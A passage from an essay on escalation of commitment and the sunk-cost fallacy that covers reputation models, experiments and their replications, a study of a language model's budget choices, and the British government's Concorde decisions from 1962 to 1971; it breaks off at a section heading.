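In the soft budget model, the funder is right to finish the project once it is under way. Other models explain why a manager might continue when finishing isn't worthwhile. In *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989) traced the problem to reputation and to information only the manager has. Changing course can reveal that the original decision was poor.

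For example, suppose half of all managers are able. Able managers choose a good project 80 percent of the time, and the rest do so 50 percent of the time. A manager privately learns that the current project is bad. If the manager cancels it, the board learns this too, and its estimate of the chance that the manager is able falls from 50 to 29 percent. If all managers continue their projects, good or bad, the estimate stays at 50 percent until the results arrive. A manager who expects to have left by then may prefer to keep spending the company's money on the bad project.

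But if the board can see for itself that the project is bad, its estimate falls to 29 percent whatever the manager does, so continuing cannot protect the manager's reputation. The model therefore predicts escalation mainly where managers know more than the people who judge them. Experiments by Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia (2009), in *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena*, support this prediction. Unequal information played a key role in when escalation occurred. This is fairly hopeful, because an organization can change who sees a project's records more easily than it can change its managers' concern for their careers.

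Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, model a manager who wants to look like a fast learner. At first the manager exaggerates the value of their own information, because bold changes suggest that they learn quickly. Later the manager becomes too cautious and resists new information, because a reversal would suggest that the earlier confidence was misplaced. This is a problem for large upfront bets, since the manager commits most boldly when least is known and becomes reluctant to adjust as better evidence arrives.

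Elected governments may behave similarly. In Majumdar and Mukand's model in *Policy Gambles*, a government worried about its reputation with voters may try a policy that both it and the voters know is unlikely to succeed, then persist with it rather than learn from experience. Bhaskar and Thomas find in *The Culture of Overconfidence* (2018) that overconfidence magnifies the waste that reputational concerns cause. Even a leader who isn't overconfident can behave worse if others think she might be.

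Reputation is one of several rational reasons to respond to past spending. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) also lists the information that past spending provides and limits on money and time. Someone who has used up most of a budget may be unable to afford an attractive alternative. Evidence that people consider sunk costs therefore does not by itself show that they are confused. But a choice that is rational for a manager can still be bad for whoever funds the project.

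These models show that persistence can be rational under certain assumptions, but they don't measure how often this happens. They do suggest a way to tell whether reputation or the soft budget constraint is the cause. If it is reputation, replacing the manager should make cancellation more likely, because a successor can cancel the project without admitting a mistake. In the soft budget model, a new manager should make no difference, because finishing the project is worthwhile whoever is in charge.

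### Collingridge on inflexible technology

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, focused on how soon people can find and repair their mistakes rather than on why they make bad forecasts. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described a dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Since better forecasting could not remove this ignorance, he recommended choices whose errors would show up quickly and cost little to correct.

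In *The Management of Scale* (1992), Collingridge applied the idea to large undertakings such as nuclear power. He argued that a technology is inflexible if it comes in large units, takes a long time to build, needs a lot of capital, and depends on specialized infrastructure. Suppose a utility orders one power station a year, each station takes eight years to build, and a design flaw appears after two years of operation. By then the utility will have ordered ten stations with the same flaw. If each station took only one year to build, it would have ordered three. The slower technology leaves the utility with more flawed stations even if its forecasters are equally capable in both cases.

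Flyvbjerg reports that each additional year of implementation is associated with a cost overrun 4.64 percentage points higher. For a project the size of Crossrail, London's $26 billion railway, that would be about $1.2 billion per year of delay. But the correlation probably overstates the cost of delay itself, because a difficult tunnel takes longer and costs more than an easy one.

IT projects fit the theory less well. Software usually needs less capital and specialized infrastructure than a power station, and engineers can change it without demolishing anything, so by Collingridge's criteria it should be among the safer bets. The median IT project in the 2022 data did finish on budget, but IT also had the fattest tail of any project type. One possible reason is that software can become hard to change once many other systems depend on it. Physical size and construction time are therefore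 imperfect guides to how hard a mistake will be to correct.

Collingridge's position is close to Lindblom's case for small steps, and Schulman's reply about threshold goals applies to both. But Collingridge still identifies a cost that an ordinary budget omits, the cost of discovering a mistake late. A sponsor who goes ahead anyway should at least include it in the budget.

### The Hiding Hand

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that underestimating costs, which all these explanations treat as a problem, can be useful. One of his examples was a paper mill at Karnaphuli, in what is now Bangladesh, which relied on bamboo from nearby forests. Soon after the mill opened, the bamboo flowered and died, as it does only once in several decades. The managers found bamboo elsewhere in the country and looked for new raw materials, which left the mill with a more varied supply. If the planners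 had foreseen the bamboo's death but not the solutions, they might never have built the mill.

Hirschman concluded that people underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ingenuity, so the two errors can cancel out. He called this mechanism the Hiding Hand because it hides the difficulties until the project is under way. It works best if the difficulties appear late, when people have invested so much money and prestige that they will try hard to find a solution. Hirschman thus saw a benefit in the same commitment that other researchers blame for escalation.

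The Hiding Hand helps only when a project turns out to be worthwhile and an accurate forecast of its difficulties would have stopped it. Suppose planners expect a project to cost 10 and return 12. It costs 16, but the staff's improvisations raise the return to 20. If the planners had foreseen the higher cost but not the higher return, they would have rejected a project with a net gain of 4.

Flyvbjerg calls Hirschman's theory unfounded and a corrupting influence on thinking about megaprojects. In 2016, he and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested it in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, using 2,062 projects to Hirschman's eleven. Benefits exceeded the forecast by enough to outweigh the cost overrun in only 22 percent of the projects. In the other 78 percent, they concluded, a "malevolent" hand hid disappointing benefits as well as high costs.

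Lavagnon Ika, a project management researcher who has also criticized Flyvbjerg's work on transport overruns, replied in 2018 that the test misrepresented Hirschman's argument. Hirschman was interested in how people solve unexpected problems and in what a project contributes to a country's long-run development. Comparing costs and benefits with their forecasts may miss much of this. For example, the managers at Karnaphuli learned to find new supplies of bamboo, a skill no planner would have listed among the mill's expected benefits.

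In a reply that same year, Flyvbjerg accepted that the Hiding Hand existed but objected that Hirschman had presented it as typical, when it appeared in only about a fifth of projects. He argued that the planning fallacy better explained the rest. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had introduced that term for the tendency to make hopeful plans while ignoring how similar projects turned out.

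Ika is right that the test leaves out part of what Hirschman valued. It also doesn't directly measure whether projects were worth building. A project that costs 15 instead of 10 and returns 28 instead of 30 counts against the Hiding Hand, but it is still a good investment, and an exaggerated fear of its difficulties might have prevented it. But Flyvbjerg has the stronger case on policy. If benefits make up for higher costs in only about a fifth of projects, a sponsor can't cite Hirschman to assume that the next project will be one of them.

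A sponsor cannot adopt the Hiding Hand as a strategy, because in Hirschman's account the planners don't know what is coming. A sponsor who knows the likely cost and conceals it to get a project started is committing strategic misrepresentation, and a funder who learns the likely cost halfway through may still have to pay for the rest.

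## Experiments on escalation of commitment

A manager may continue a failing project to protect their reputation, and a funder may pay for its second half because finishing is the best option left. Psychologists have proposed that people might also persist for less sensible reasons, either because they have already paid or because stopping would mean admitting a mistake. These motives are hard to isolate in real projects, since the sponsors who have spent the most often have the least left to pay. Experimenters can vary how much someone has spent, or who decided to spend it, while keeping the project's prospects the same.

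### Responsibility for a failing choice

Barry Staw's 1976 paper *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* introduced the idea of escalation of commitment with an experiment. Staw asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to act as financial executives at a company with declining earnings. The company had $10 million for extra research and development, and all of it had to go to one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Some students studied the divisions' past results, chose a division, and briefly justified their choice in writing. Others learned that another executive had already chosen.

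Staw then moved the scenario forward five years and gave the students new figures. In some students' figures, the division given the first $10 million was profitable again while the other was still declining. The rest saw the reverse. Each student then divided another $20 million between the two divisions in any proportion. Staw measured commitment by how much went to the previously funded division.

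Students gave that division more if they had chosen it themselves, and more if it had done badly. Those who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it the most. Staw explained this as self-justification, in which people invest more so they can go on believing that their original decision was sound. People who inherited the decision, or whose choice succeeded, have no need to justify it, so the theory predicts unusually high spending in only one of the four groups. This pattern is called an interaction between responsibility and bad news. Staw found one, but it was the weakest of his results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) attributes about 2 percent of the variation in allocations to the interaction, compared with 6 percent for responsibility and 7 percent for bad news.

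The responsibility effect may also reflect students' preferences. Students who chose a division presumably preferred it, while many of those who inherited a choice probably got the division they would have rejected. The students who chose for themselves would then tend to give the original division more money even if nobody had anything to justify. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind in 2009. It predicts a difference after good news as well as bad, so it doesn't explain the interaction.

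Staw's experiment showed that responsibility changed people's decisions, but not which group decided badly. Students saw each division's past profits, but not how much another million dollars of research would earn there, and a struggling division might need the research more than a thriving one.

### The amount already spent

Staw varied who had made the first investment but not its size. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested whether the amount matters. They asked 61 students to imagine buying a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for one to Wisconsin, then finding that the trips were on the same weekend. The students were to assume that they would enjoy Wisconsin more and could not sell or return either ticket. The money was gone either way, yet 33 of the 61 chose Michigan. Some of them may have doubted that they would enjoy Wisconsin more,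 since a trip that costs twice as much is usually better.

Their best-known study used real purchases. The first 60 people to buy season tickets for the Ohio University Theater's 1982–83 season paid $15, $13 or $8, depending on a randomly assigned discount. Over the first five plays, people who paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, versus 3.32 for those with the $2 discount and 3.29 for those with the $7 discount. Over the last five plays, the groups no longer differed significantly.

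The theater result is weaker than its fame suggests. Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who had bought tickets as couples, which left fewer than 20 in each group. The early differences in attendance were statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. Also, if people attend plays to avoid wasting what they paid, those who saved $7 should have attended less than those who saved $2, but the two groups' attendance was almost identical.

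Arkes and Blumer also asked students to imagine running an airline company that was developing a plane invisible to radar. When the $10 million project was 90 percent complete, a competitor began selling a similar plane that was faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10 percent of the money to finish. Another group read that the company had spent nothing so far and that an employee wanted $1 million to develop such a plane. Only 10 of those 60 students agreed.

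A plane developed for $1 million may sound inferior to one developed for $10 million, so Arkes and Blumer repeated the employee's proposal with a price of $10 million. Again, 10 of 60 agreed. But the new group would have to pay $10 million for a finished plane, while the original group needed only $1 million more. The higher price is a good reason to refuse, even for someone who ignores sunk costs. Neither comparison keeps both the quality of the plane and the remaining cost the same. The competitor's plane was better in every version, though, so it is still hard to see why 85 percent of the original group wanted to finish.

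People may have continued because spending money made them more hopeful. When Arkes and Blumer asked students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success, the average estimate was 41 percent among those who had already invested and 34 percent among those who had not. The researchers couldn't tell whether hope made people continue or people became hopeful to justify continuing.

They explained the sunk cost effect partly with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. In this theory, each additional dollar lost hurts less than the one before. The economist Richard Thaler had applied the idea to a football game in a snowstorm. Suppose a loss of *x* dollars feels as bad as −√*x*. The game is worth 3 units of pleasure, and the storm is as unpleasant as losing $9, which also comes to 3 units. Someone with a free ticket is indifferent about going.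 Someone who paid $16 compares

*going: 3 − √(16 + 9) = −2*

*staying home: −√16 = −4*

and decides to go. The $16 is gone either way, but on top of that loss the storm adds only 1 unit of displeasure instead of 3.

Prospect theory describes the pattern but doesn't explain why people find it so hard to write off a past payment. Arkes and Blumer suggested that people don't want to appear wasteful. Economics courses didn't seem to help, since the effect was no smaller among students who had taken them.

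Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) combined experiments on escalation in a meta-analysis, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, to identify what makes it more likely. They concluded that researchers had concentrated on features of the project and the psychology of the decision maker, and had neglected social and structural factors. This is a serious gap for public projects, where decision makers answer to voters, partners and contractors. Sleesman later helped review studies of entrepreneurs, government agencies and Mount Everest climbers, and found that positivity was a consistent factor across them. This is consistent with the more hopeful forecasts for the unfinished plane. But many sunk cost experiments use hypothetical stories much like the one about the plane, and combining studies doesn't remove that shared flaw.

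### Attempts to repeat Staw's result

Failures to reproduce Staw's finding go back decades. In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, Singer and Singer (1986) repeated only the condition in which participants had chosen a division that then failed, and observed no escalation. Some participants cut the division's funding, and others split the money about evenly. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but that escalation could occur without them.

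Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's story to 365 Polish speakers, about 50 percent more participants than in the original. They found no escalation. Participants gave more money to the division that was doing better, and neither skill with numbers nor a reflective style of thinking predicted who would stay with a failing one. But they did not ask participants to justify their first choice in writing, because they thought that writing might improve people's memory of the case. If writing down reasons commits people to a choice, leaving out that step could have removed the effect.

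Dhanda and colleagues followed the original materials more closely and recruited 400 adults online in 2018. The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars, that participants allocated out of $20 million to the division that had received the earlier funding.

| | Participant chose the division | Someone else chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Good news | 11.49 | 9.02 |
| Bad news | 8.41 | 6.99 |

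Responsibility again raised commitment (*d* = 0.41). But bad news lowered commitment (*d* = 0.53), whereas Staw had found that it raised it, and responsibility and news did not interact significantly. Participants who had made the first choice gave the division $2.47 million more than the others after good news and $1.42 million more after bad news. The gap was, if anything, smaller after bad news, when self-justification should have made it larger. The preference explanation fits these figures better, because people who like a division will favor it whatever the news.

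Even people who had chosen the failing division gave it less than half the money. They were slower to abandon it than people who had inherited it, but they too correctly shifted money away from it. In a separate study of 568 people, Dhanda and colleagues also failed to reproduce a 2007 finding that responsibility and the prospect of regret increase escalation. That study used a story about a $10 bet on when a bus would arrive.

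Other results are mixed. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment with simulated managerial decisions that found escalation, a marketing experiment that did not, and one in which German participants escalated but Chinese participants did not. FORRT's public catalog of replications lists the Polish study as a failed replication of *Knee-deep in the big muddy* and a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed. The most consistent finding is that people sometimes favor a course of action they chose themselves. There is little evidence that failure makes them favor it more.

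### When participants can lose money

In most of these experiments, participants had no money of their own at risk. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, re-examined Staw's idea in an economics experiment where participants' decisions determined their earnings. They varied whether participants were responsible for an earlier investment, whether the news about it was good or bad, and whether the news came with a gain or a loss. Participants responded differently to bad news when it involved a financial loss and they had been responsible for the investment. Responsibility may therefore matter, but under narrower conditions than Staw's original result suggested.

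Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found the opposite of the sunk cost fallacy. In their experiment, a project needed an initial investment to start, and participants then decided whether to invest more to finish it. The larger the initial investment, the less likely they were to continue. The usual bias did appear in hypothetical scenarios. An earlier version of the paper, *Still in search of the sunk cost bias* (2020), reports that even people with a strong bias in the hypothetical scenarios showed the reverse effect when they had money at stake. Responsibility for the initial investment made no difference.

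Neither of Arkes and Blumer's explanations fits these results. People who particularly disliked waste didn't react more strongly to past spending. Participants facing a loss became less willing to invest, although the prospect theory explanation predicts they will take more risks. Negrini and colleagues suggest the reverse effect comes from caution. A person who thinks about the experiment's money separately from the rest of their wealth may feel poorer after a large first payment, and so be less willing to risk more.

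Quitting a project because of past losses is as much a mistake as continuing it because of them. A government biased toward quitting would abandon projects worth completing, and might win praise for its discipline.

The reverse effect is not universal either. Białek and colleagues cite evidence of the usual bias in penny auctions, where every bidder pays but only the highest bidder wins. They also cite a study of doctors who continued an unsuccessful treatment they would not have started for another patient with the same symptoms. Past spending can evidently make people either more or less likely to continue, so it would be risky to assume that every sponsor needs encouragement to stop.

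### Accountability and trust

If people escalate to defend their decisions, how much they escalate might depend on how others will judge them. Simonson and Staw tested this in *Deescalation Strategies* (1992) and found that people escalated less when they had to account for how they made a decision, and tended to escalate more when they had to account for its results. A plausible explanation is that people judged on results have a motive to gamble on a recovery, while people judged on method can safely stop if they have good reasons.

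Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tried to reproduce the finding from *Deescalation strategies* in 2021. Their first experiment followed the original as closely as possible, and their second used a stronger form of accountability and a larger sample. Neither kind of accountability had an effect in either experiment. FORRT's record for the paper lists no other replication.

An organization may still want to judge people by their reasoning, since a careful decision can turn out badly. But the 1992 result failed to replicate, so it is no longer a good reason to expect that judging people this way will get failing projects stopped. The failed replication doesn't show that accountability is useless, because explaining a choice to an experimenter is much less frightening than facing a parliamentary inquiry or losing a job.

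Other people can also reward persistence. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) recruited 3,888 people for three experiments. They adapted the familiar scenario in which a company's nearly finished product faces a superior competitor. In the first experiment, 429 people read about a chief executive who either finished the product or cut the company's losses. Participants rated the executive who finished it as having more integrity and benevolence, but not significantly more ability.

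In the second experiment, 602 observers played a trust game. Each observer received a small sum of money and could send any part of it to another player after learning whether that player had chosen to continue or stop in the story. The experimenters tripled whatever the observer sent, and the other player could return some of it. Observers sent an average of 60 percent of their money to players who had continued and 47 percent to those who had stopped, a relative difference of 29 percent before rounding.

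This trust was partly justified. In the third experiment, 1,589 people made the choice themselves, and those who continued returned 35 percent of the tripled money, compared with 31 percent for those who stopped. In a dissertation, Umphres (2020) also found that observers rated decision makers who continued after a prior investment as more competent, warm and confident. The preference reversed when there had been no prior investment, so observers seem to value keeping a commitment rather than spending itself. These studies involved small sums and strangers, and the effect could be larger or smaller for a minister whose record voters have watched for years.

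In Kanodia and colleagues' reputation model, the manager continues in order to hide a bad choice, but Dorison's observers knew that the competitor's product was better and still trusted the person who continued. Opening a project's records to its board might therefore remove the motive to hide a bad choice without removing the motive to gain trust by persisting. But the experiments don't show that a desire for trust causes people to persist, because participants were about as likely to continue when nobody would see their choice as when an observer would. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have already absorbed other people's standards, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

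### A language model as the investor

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted Staw's experiment for a language model, using 6,500 trials across four studies with o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In the basic version, the model gave a failing division an average of $4.65 million out of $20 million when the model had made the original choice, and $5.18 million when it had inherited the choice. It gave successful divisions about $14 million either way. The model thus withdrew more money from failing divisions than Dhanda's human participants did, and it withdrew slightly more when it was responsible for the original choice.

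The results changed when the prompt gave the model a personal history. Barkett and colleagues told the model it was an executive who had championed a declining division for more than two decades, held stock options tied to that division, was going through a divorce, and had a child's college tuition to pay. On average, it then gave the division 69 percent of a $50 million budget. But an executive with those stock options has a selfish reason to fund the division regardless of what the company has already spent, so this may not be escalation in Staw's sense. The researchers also report that two models deciding as equals escalated in 99 percent of trials, although some of the averages in that study contradict one another. Newer models may behave differently. An agency that asks a model about a struggling project could ask the question with and without the project's history and compare the answers.

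### From individual choices to public projects

In 1981, the United States Senate debated whether to keep funding the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway. Senator Denton argued that stopping after an investment of $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer present this as sunk cost reasoning, but they acknowledge that senators may have had other motives. A politician who wants a canal for the jobs can make the same speech. The speech shows that Denton expected the argument to persuade people, so it is better evidence of how his audience reasoned than of how he did.

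Arkes and Blumer also quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building plants before opponents could organize, arguing that nobody sensible would cancel a $2.5 billion construction project. The researchers call this reasoning irrational, but as in Dewatripont and Maskin's refinancing model, the plan could work even if the government ignored sunk costs.

Paid experiments may be a worse guide to governments than hypothetical ones in one respect, even though they look more realistic. Participants in paid experiments risk their own earnings, and Negrini and colleagues attribute the reverse effect to caution about losses. Ministers spend other people's money, as participants in the hypothetical scenarios did, so the usual bias toward escalation may be more common in government than the paid experiments suggest. Unlike those hypothetical spenders, though, ministers have their careers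 at stake.

The effect may also be too short-lived to explain a long project. The theater customers' response to the ticket price had disappeared after about six months. If a payment's influence fades that quickly, the first payment can't explain why a railway project continues for ten years. New spending each year might renew the effect, but a task that takes a few minutes can't test this.

Large projects also tend to outlast the people who approved them. A new government that takes over its predecessor's project is in a similar position to Staw's students who inherited a decision. In Dhanda's replication, people in that position gave 7 percentage points less of the budget to a failing division than people who had chosen it did. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, studied a working organization and found conditional support for giving later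 decisions to someone who didn't make the first one. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that having persisted too long with a failing project affected later escalation differently from having given up too early on a promising one. An agency that cancelled a project too early may therefore treat its next one differently from an agency that persisted too long.

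A difference of 7 percent of the budget could affect a close decision about whether to stop, but it is unlikely to keep a project going for years if the remaining cost is far greater than the remaining benefit. Contracts, political support and the expectation of a rescue are more plausible explanations for such projects than the sunk cost fallacy alone. Experimenters remove most of these pressures to isolate the effect of past spending, so researchers have to study them in the history of real projects.

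## Concorde, 1962 to 1976

The sunk-cost fallacy is also called the Concorde fallacy, after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France built together. In 1976 the biologists Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle criticized the theory that animals are less likely to desert their young the more they have already invested in them. They argued that natural selection should favor parents that respond to future prospects, and compared the theory's reasoning to that of a government that keeps paying for Concorde because it has already spent so much. In 1999 Hal Arkes, who had earlier run the theater-ticket study, and Peter Ayton asked whether animals commit the fallacy. They found no clear case, and suggested that adult humans commit it because they apply a rule against waste too widely. Neither the 1976 paper nor the 1999 one studied the aircraft itself.

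The British records make such a study possible. Owen's *Concorde* (2002) contains Cabinet papers and the recollections of ministers, officials and engineers who met in London in 1998. For several dates, the papers record how much Britain had spent, how much it still had to spend, how much it might recover, and its lawyers' estimate of the cost of withdrawing. They contain much less about French decisions.

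### The treaty of November 1962

A committee of engineers from government and industry recommended a supersonic airliner in 1959, and British ministers began looking for a partner to share the cost. Aubrey Jones, then the minister for the aircraft industry, later gave another motive. The Treasury kept canceling aircraft projects, and he thought a joint one would be harder to cancel. Of the United States and France, only France was interested.

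By November 1962 officials estimated that development, including prototypes and production tooling, would cost Britain and France a combined £150 million. They allowed a margin of at least £20 million either way and thought the cost was more likely to rise than fall. The commonly quoted range of £150–170 million is the upper half of this estimate. Popular accounts sometimes give £70 million, a figure that isn't in the Cabinet paper. It is probably one country's share mistaken for the total, since half the estimate would have been between £65 million and £85 million.

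The aircraft looked like a poor investment from the start. Spreading the development cost over 170 sales would have added nearly £1 million to the price of each aircraft, but officials expected to sell "substantially less than 170". The manufacturers would not put their own money into development, and Britain's state airline said that on commercial grounds it would rather not commit itself. Watkins claims in *The Concorde Supersonic Transport* that the Treasury never appraised the project. But according to the Cabinet paper, the Treasury helped review the cost figures, and one of its ministers argued that the aircraft was not commercially viable.

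Sir Peter Baldwin, then a Cabinet secretariat official, recalled how R. A. Butler, who chaired the committee on the project, summed up for his colleagues: "I think you will do it", and "I think you will rue it". The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, then said he would not let the French president, Charles de Gaulle, do it alone. Britain also wanted to join the European Economic Community, and France could veto its entry. Johnman and Lynch (2002), in *A Treaty too Far?*, conclude that technological and political motives outweighed economic ones for both governments. Past spending can't explain the decision to go ahead, because Britain had paid for little more than research and design studies.

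In the treaty's seven short articles, Britain and France agreed to share the work, spending and sales revenue equally, but they set no limit on the cost, no date for reconsidering the project and no terms for leaving it. They created a standing committee of officials to supervise progress, but its task was to make sure the program was carried out. The commitment had grown during drafting. In July 1962 the draft covered only further feasibility studies, for which the Treasury had set a limit of £50,000. By early November it covered designing an aircraft, and by the end of the month it covered developing and producing one.

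The break clause was left out deliberately. Eileen Denza, a government lawyer, said her colleagues had pointed out that this was unusual and were told that the French were usually the ones who backed out. Peter Thorneycroft, the minister who did most of the negotiating, told an aide that nobody could start something so large with the French on the assumption that it would stop. Both explanations treat lock-in as an advantage, which it can be, since neither country's half of the airliner was useful unless the other finished its own. But without a break clause, Britain had no agreed way to leave either.

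### Cost estimates by date

The table gives the main estimates of development cost in millions of pounds, at the prices of each date. Where a paper gives only the total or only the British share, the other figure follows from the equal split.

| Date | Both countries | British half | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1962 | 150 | 75 | To certification |
| June 1966 | 370 | 185 | To certification |
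| June 1966 | 500 | 250 | Including later development and contingencies |
| July 1967 | 550–600 | 275–300 | Including later development and contingencies |
| March 1974 | 1,070 | 535 | To certification |

The cost of developing Concorde to certification rose about sevenfold between 1962 and 1974. Watkins attributes about a third of the increase to inflation, a third to extra development work, and a fifth to errors in the first estimates. Excluding inflation, the overrun was roughly 400 percent. Owen repeats a claim that the cost rose tenfold, to more than £1,700 million, but that figure appears to cover public spending on the whole program, not just development.

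Some of the extra work came from the design itself. Nick Gardner, who was responsible for the development cost estimates, described how the aircraft grew so heavy that it needed a larger wheel, which no longer fitted in the wing. The engineers made room by adding a bulge, which increased drag, so the aircraft needed more fuel, a heavier structure to carry it, and then a still larger wheel. Watkins adds that the manufacturers earned less when an agreed design overran but were paid more when the design changed, so they had a reason to propose changes.

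At least one person forecast the growth fairly well. In 1967 Peter Champion, who worked for the British Aircraft Corporation, compared Concorde with earlier projects and predicted a weight of 400,000 pounds. The actual weight was 405,000. He also expected certification in 1974, which was much later than the official schedule but still a year or two too early. Colleagues called his paper "dangerous nonsense" and his managing director told him to tear it up, although the director later accepted it.

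### The attempt to leave, 1964–65

The Labour government elected in October 1964 inherited a large balance-of-payments deficit. Within days it announced that it wanted to re-examine Concorde, intending to cancel it. Roy Jenkins, the minister responsible, was not in the Cabinet and heard of the plan the day before the Cabinet approved it. France replied that it expected Britain to keep its word, and left open the possibility of suing at the International Court of Justice. The British government's lawyers advised that Britain would lose such a case.

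Jenkins remembered them putting the damages at about £200 million. That seems high for early 1965, since even in mid-1966 Britain's whole share of the development cost up to certification was only £185 million. The Cabinet minutes for January 1968 give the same £200 million figure, so he may have been remembering later advice. Denza, who researched the question, said the damages figure kept rising with the cost of the aircraft.

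It rose because a court would have made Britain compensate France for its losses. If France had finished the aircraft alone, its main loss would have been the half of the remaining cost that Britain no longer paid. Call that half *R*, the return Britain expected from continuing *B*, and the chance that Britain would have to pay *p*. Continuing cost *R* and brought in *B*, while leaving cost *pR* on average. Continuing was therefore the better choice if

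*B > (1 − p) × R*

If Britain was certain to pay, *p* was 1, and any return was enough to justify continuing. The missing break clause had made Britain's future spending almost as hard to avoid as its past spending was to recover. A government in that position behaves much as if it were committing the sunk-cost fallacy, even if it ignores past spending.

According to *When Missions Fail* (Kelsey, 2023), the Cabinet considered the lawyers' advice as well as a warning from Jenkins that the British Aircraft Corporation could not survive losing both Concorde and the TSR-2, a bomber that ministers also wanted to cancel. In January 1965 ministers announced that they would honor the Concorde treaty, and that year they canceled the TSR-2 and two other military aircraft.

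The legal threat and the state of the aircraft industry explain this decision better than past spending does. Britain had spent only about £40 million by mid-1966, and presumably less when the decision was made. Sir Richard Way, Jenkins's senior official, did come close to treating past spending as a reason to go on when he told the Treasury in 1964 that the project should have been stopped before it absorbed so much money and industrial capacity. Jenkins thought the clumsy announcement had saved Concorde, because the French had doubts of their own and Britain could probably have arranged "a quiet funeral" by approaching them confidentially.

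### Reviews and conditions, 1966–68

In June 1966 Sir Burke Trend, the Cabinet secretary, briefed the prime minister, Harold Wilson, on Concorde. Britain still had about £210 million to spend, including contingencies, and might recover £30–35 million through a levy on sales if the manufacturers sold 150 aircraft. Trend judged the economic case for withdrawing "stronger than ever", but the Attorney-General saw no legally defensible way to withdraw. Trend concluded that in practice Britain could leave only if France agreed. On that advice, continuing was consistent with the forward-looking rule. The estimate of remaining spending was less reliable, and by 1974 Britain's share of the costs up to certification had nearly tripled.

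A year later Trend was more skeptical of the reasons for staying. He asked whether France would really go to court, and noted that continuing had not softened French opposition to British membership of the EEC. He suggested an independent review, partly because a damning report might give both governments a respectable excuse to stop.

In January 1968 the Cabinet had fuller figures. Canceling would save about £200 million, but Britain would owe its own manufacturers £50 million and might owe France up to £200 million. Britain could also wait until 1969, when poor sales might give it legal grounds to leave without paying damages. Waiting would cost another £100 million, and Britain would still owe the manufacturers £50 million.

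Leaving in 1969 would therefore save 200 − 100 − 50, or £50 million. Leaving at once would save £150 million minus any damages. If the chance of paying the full £200 million in damages was one half, the two choices were equally good on average. Ministers believed the chance was much higher, so waiting made sense, provided leaving in 1969 was a real option.

Tony Benn, the minister in charge, proposed asking France to agree that the project would end unless airlines placed a minimum number of firm orders. Some of his colleagues predicted that in 1969 someone would inevitably argue that a little more time and money could solve the remaining problems. In 1968, Benn did get the French minister to agree that they should judge Concorde by its commercial prospects. But according to Sakade's *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage*, by the end of 1969 the two governments disagreed about what this meant.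 Britain thought it could cancel if the aircraft was uneconomic, but France wanted to proceed whatever the cost, so the agreement never gave Britain a way out.

Repeated reviews may also have done some harm. Christopher Benjamin, an official on the project, wondered whether Concorde could have gone on sale before most airlines chose the Boeing 747 if the government had fully committed to it. Going on sale earlier might have sold a few more aircraft, but it would not have made Concorde cheap to fly.

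### Advice the Cabinet did not see, 1970–71

The Conservatives returned to power in June 1970 under Edward Heath. Officials at the Ministry of Technology told their new minister, Geoffrey Rippon, that canceling would save about £150 million and that continuing through the next year's test flights would effectively commit Britain to the project for good. Board of Trade officials urged their own minister to argue for cancellation. Foreign Office officials now doubted that withdrawal would much affect the talks on joining the EEC.

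Kelsey found that little of this reached the Cabinet. Rippon told his colleagues that it was too early to judge Concorde's prospects and stressed the need to keep France friendly. The minister at the Board of Trade avoided the question of whether to continue. Rippon had been a junior minister in the Ministry of Aviation when the project began, so he may have been defending a decision he had helped to make. But he also strongly supported joining Europe, which would have been enough to explain his position.

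His conduct fits the model of Kanodia and colleagues, in which bad projects survive when their managers know more than the people judging them. But it doesn't fully explain the outcome, because the Cabinet soon had a frank assessment. In September 1970, according to Sakade, Trend advised ministers that even if they wrote off everything already spent, any further spending would also be a loss on the most favorable assumptions. Trend was right to set aside the sunk costs. Heath and his ministers understood that Concorde would never make a profit, but they continued the project at least until the test results of March 1971.

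By November 1971 Heath had rescued Rolls-Royce, which made the engines, from bankruptcy, and was negotiating to enter the EEC. He also refused to risk a case at the International Court. That month Lord Rothschild, who ran a new policy unit serving the whole Cabinet, opened a report by calling Concorde "a commercial disaster" that "should never have been started". He still advised continuing, for political reasons. His advice was consistent with his criticism if withdrawing would have done enough harm.

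The government was also considering the BAC 3-11, an ordinary wide-bodied airliner. Ministers agreed that it would benefit the aircraft industry, but rejected it in December 1970, partly because they couldn't afford it alongside Concorde.

### The lost orders and the decision of 1974

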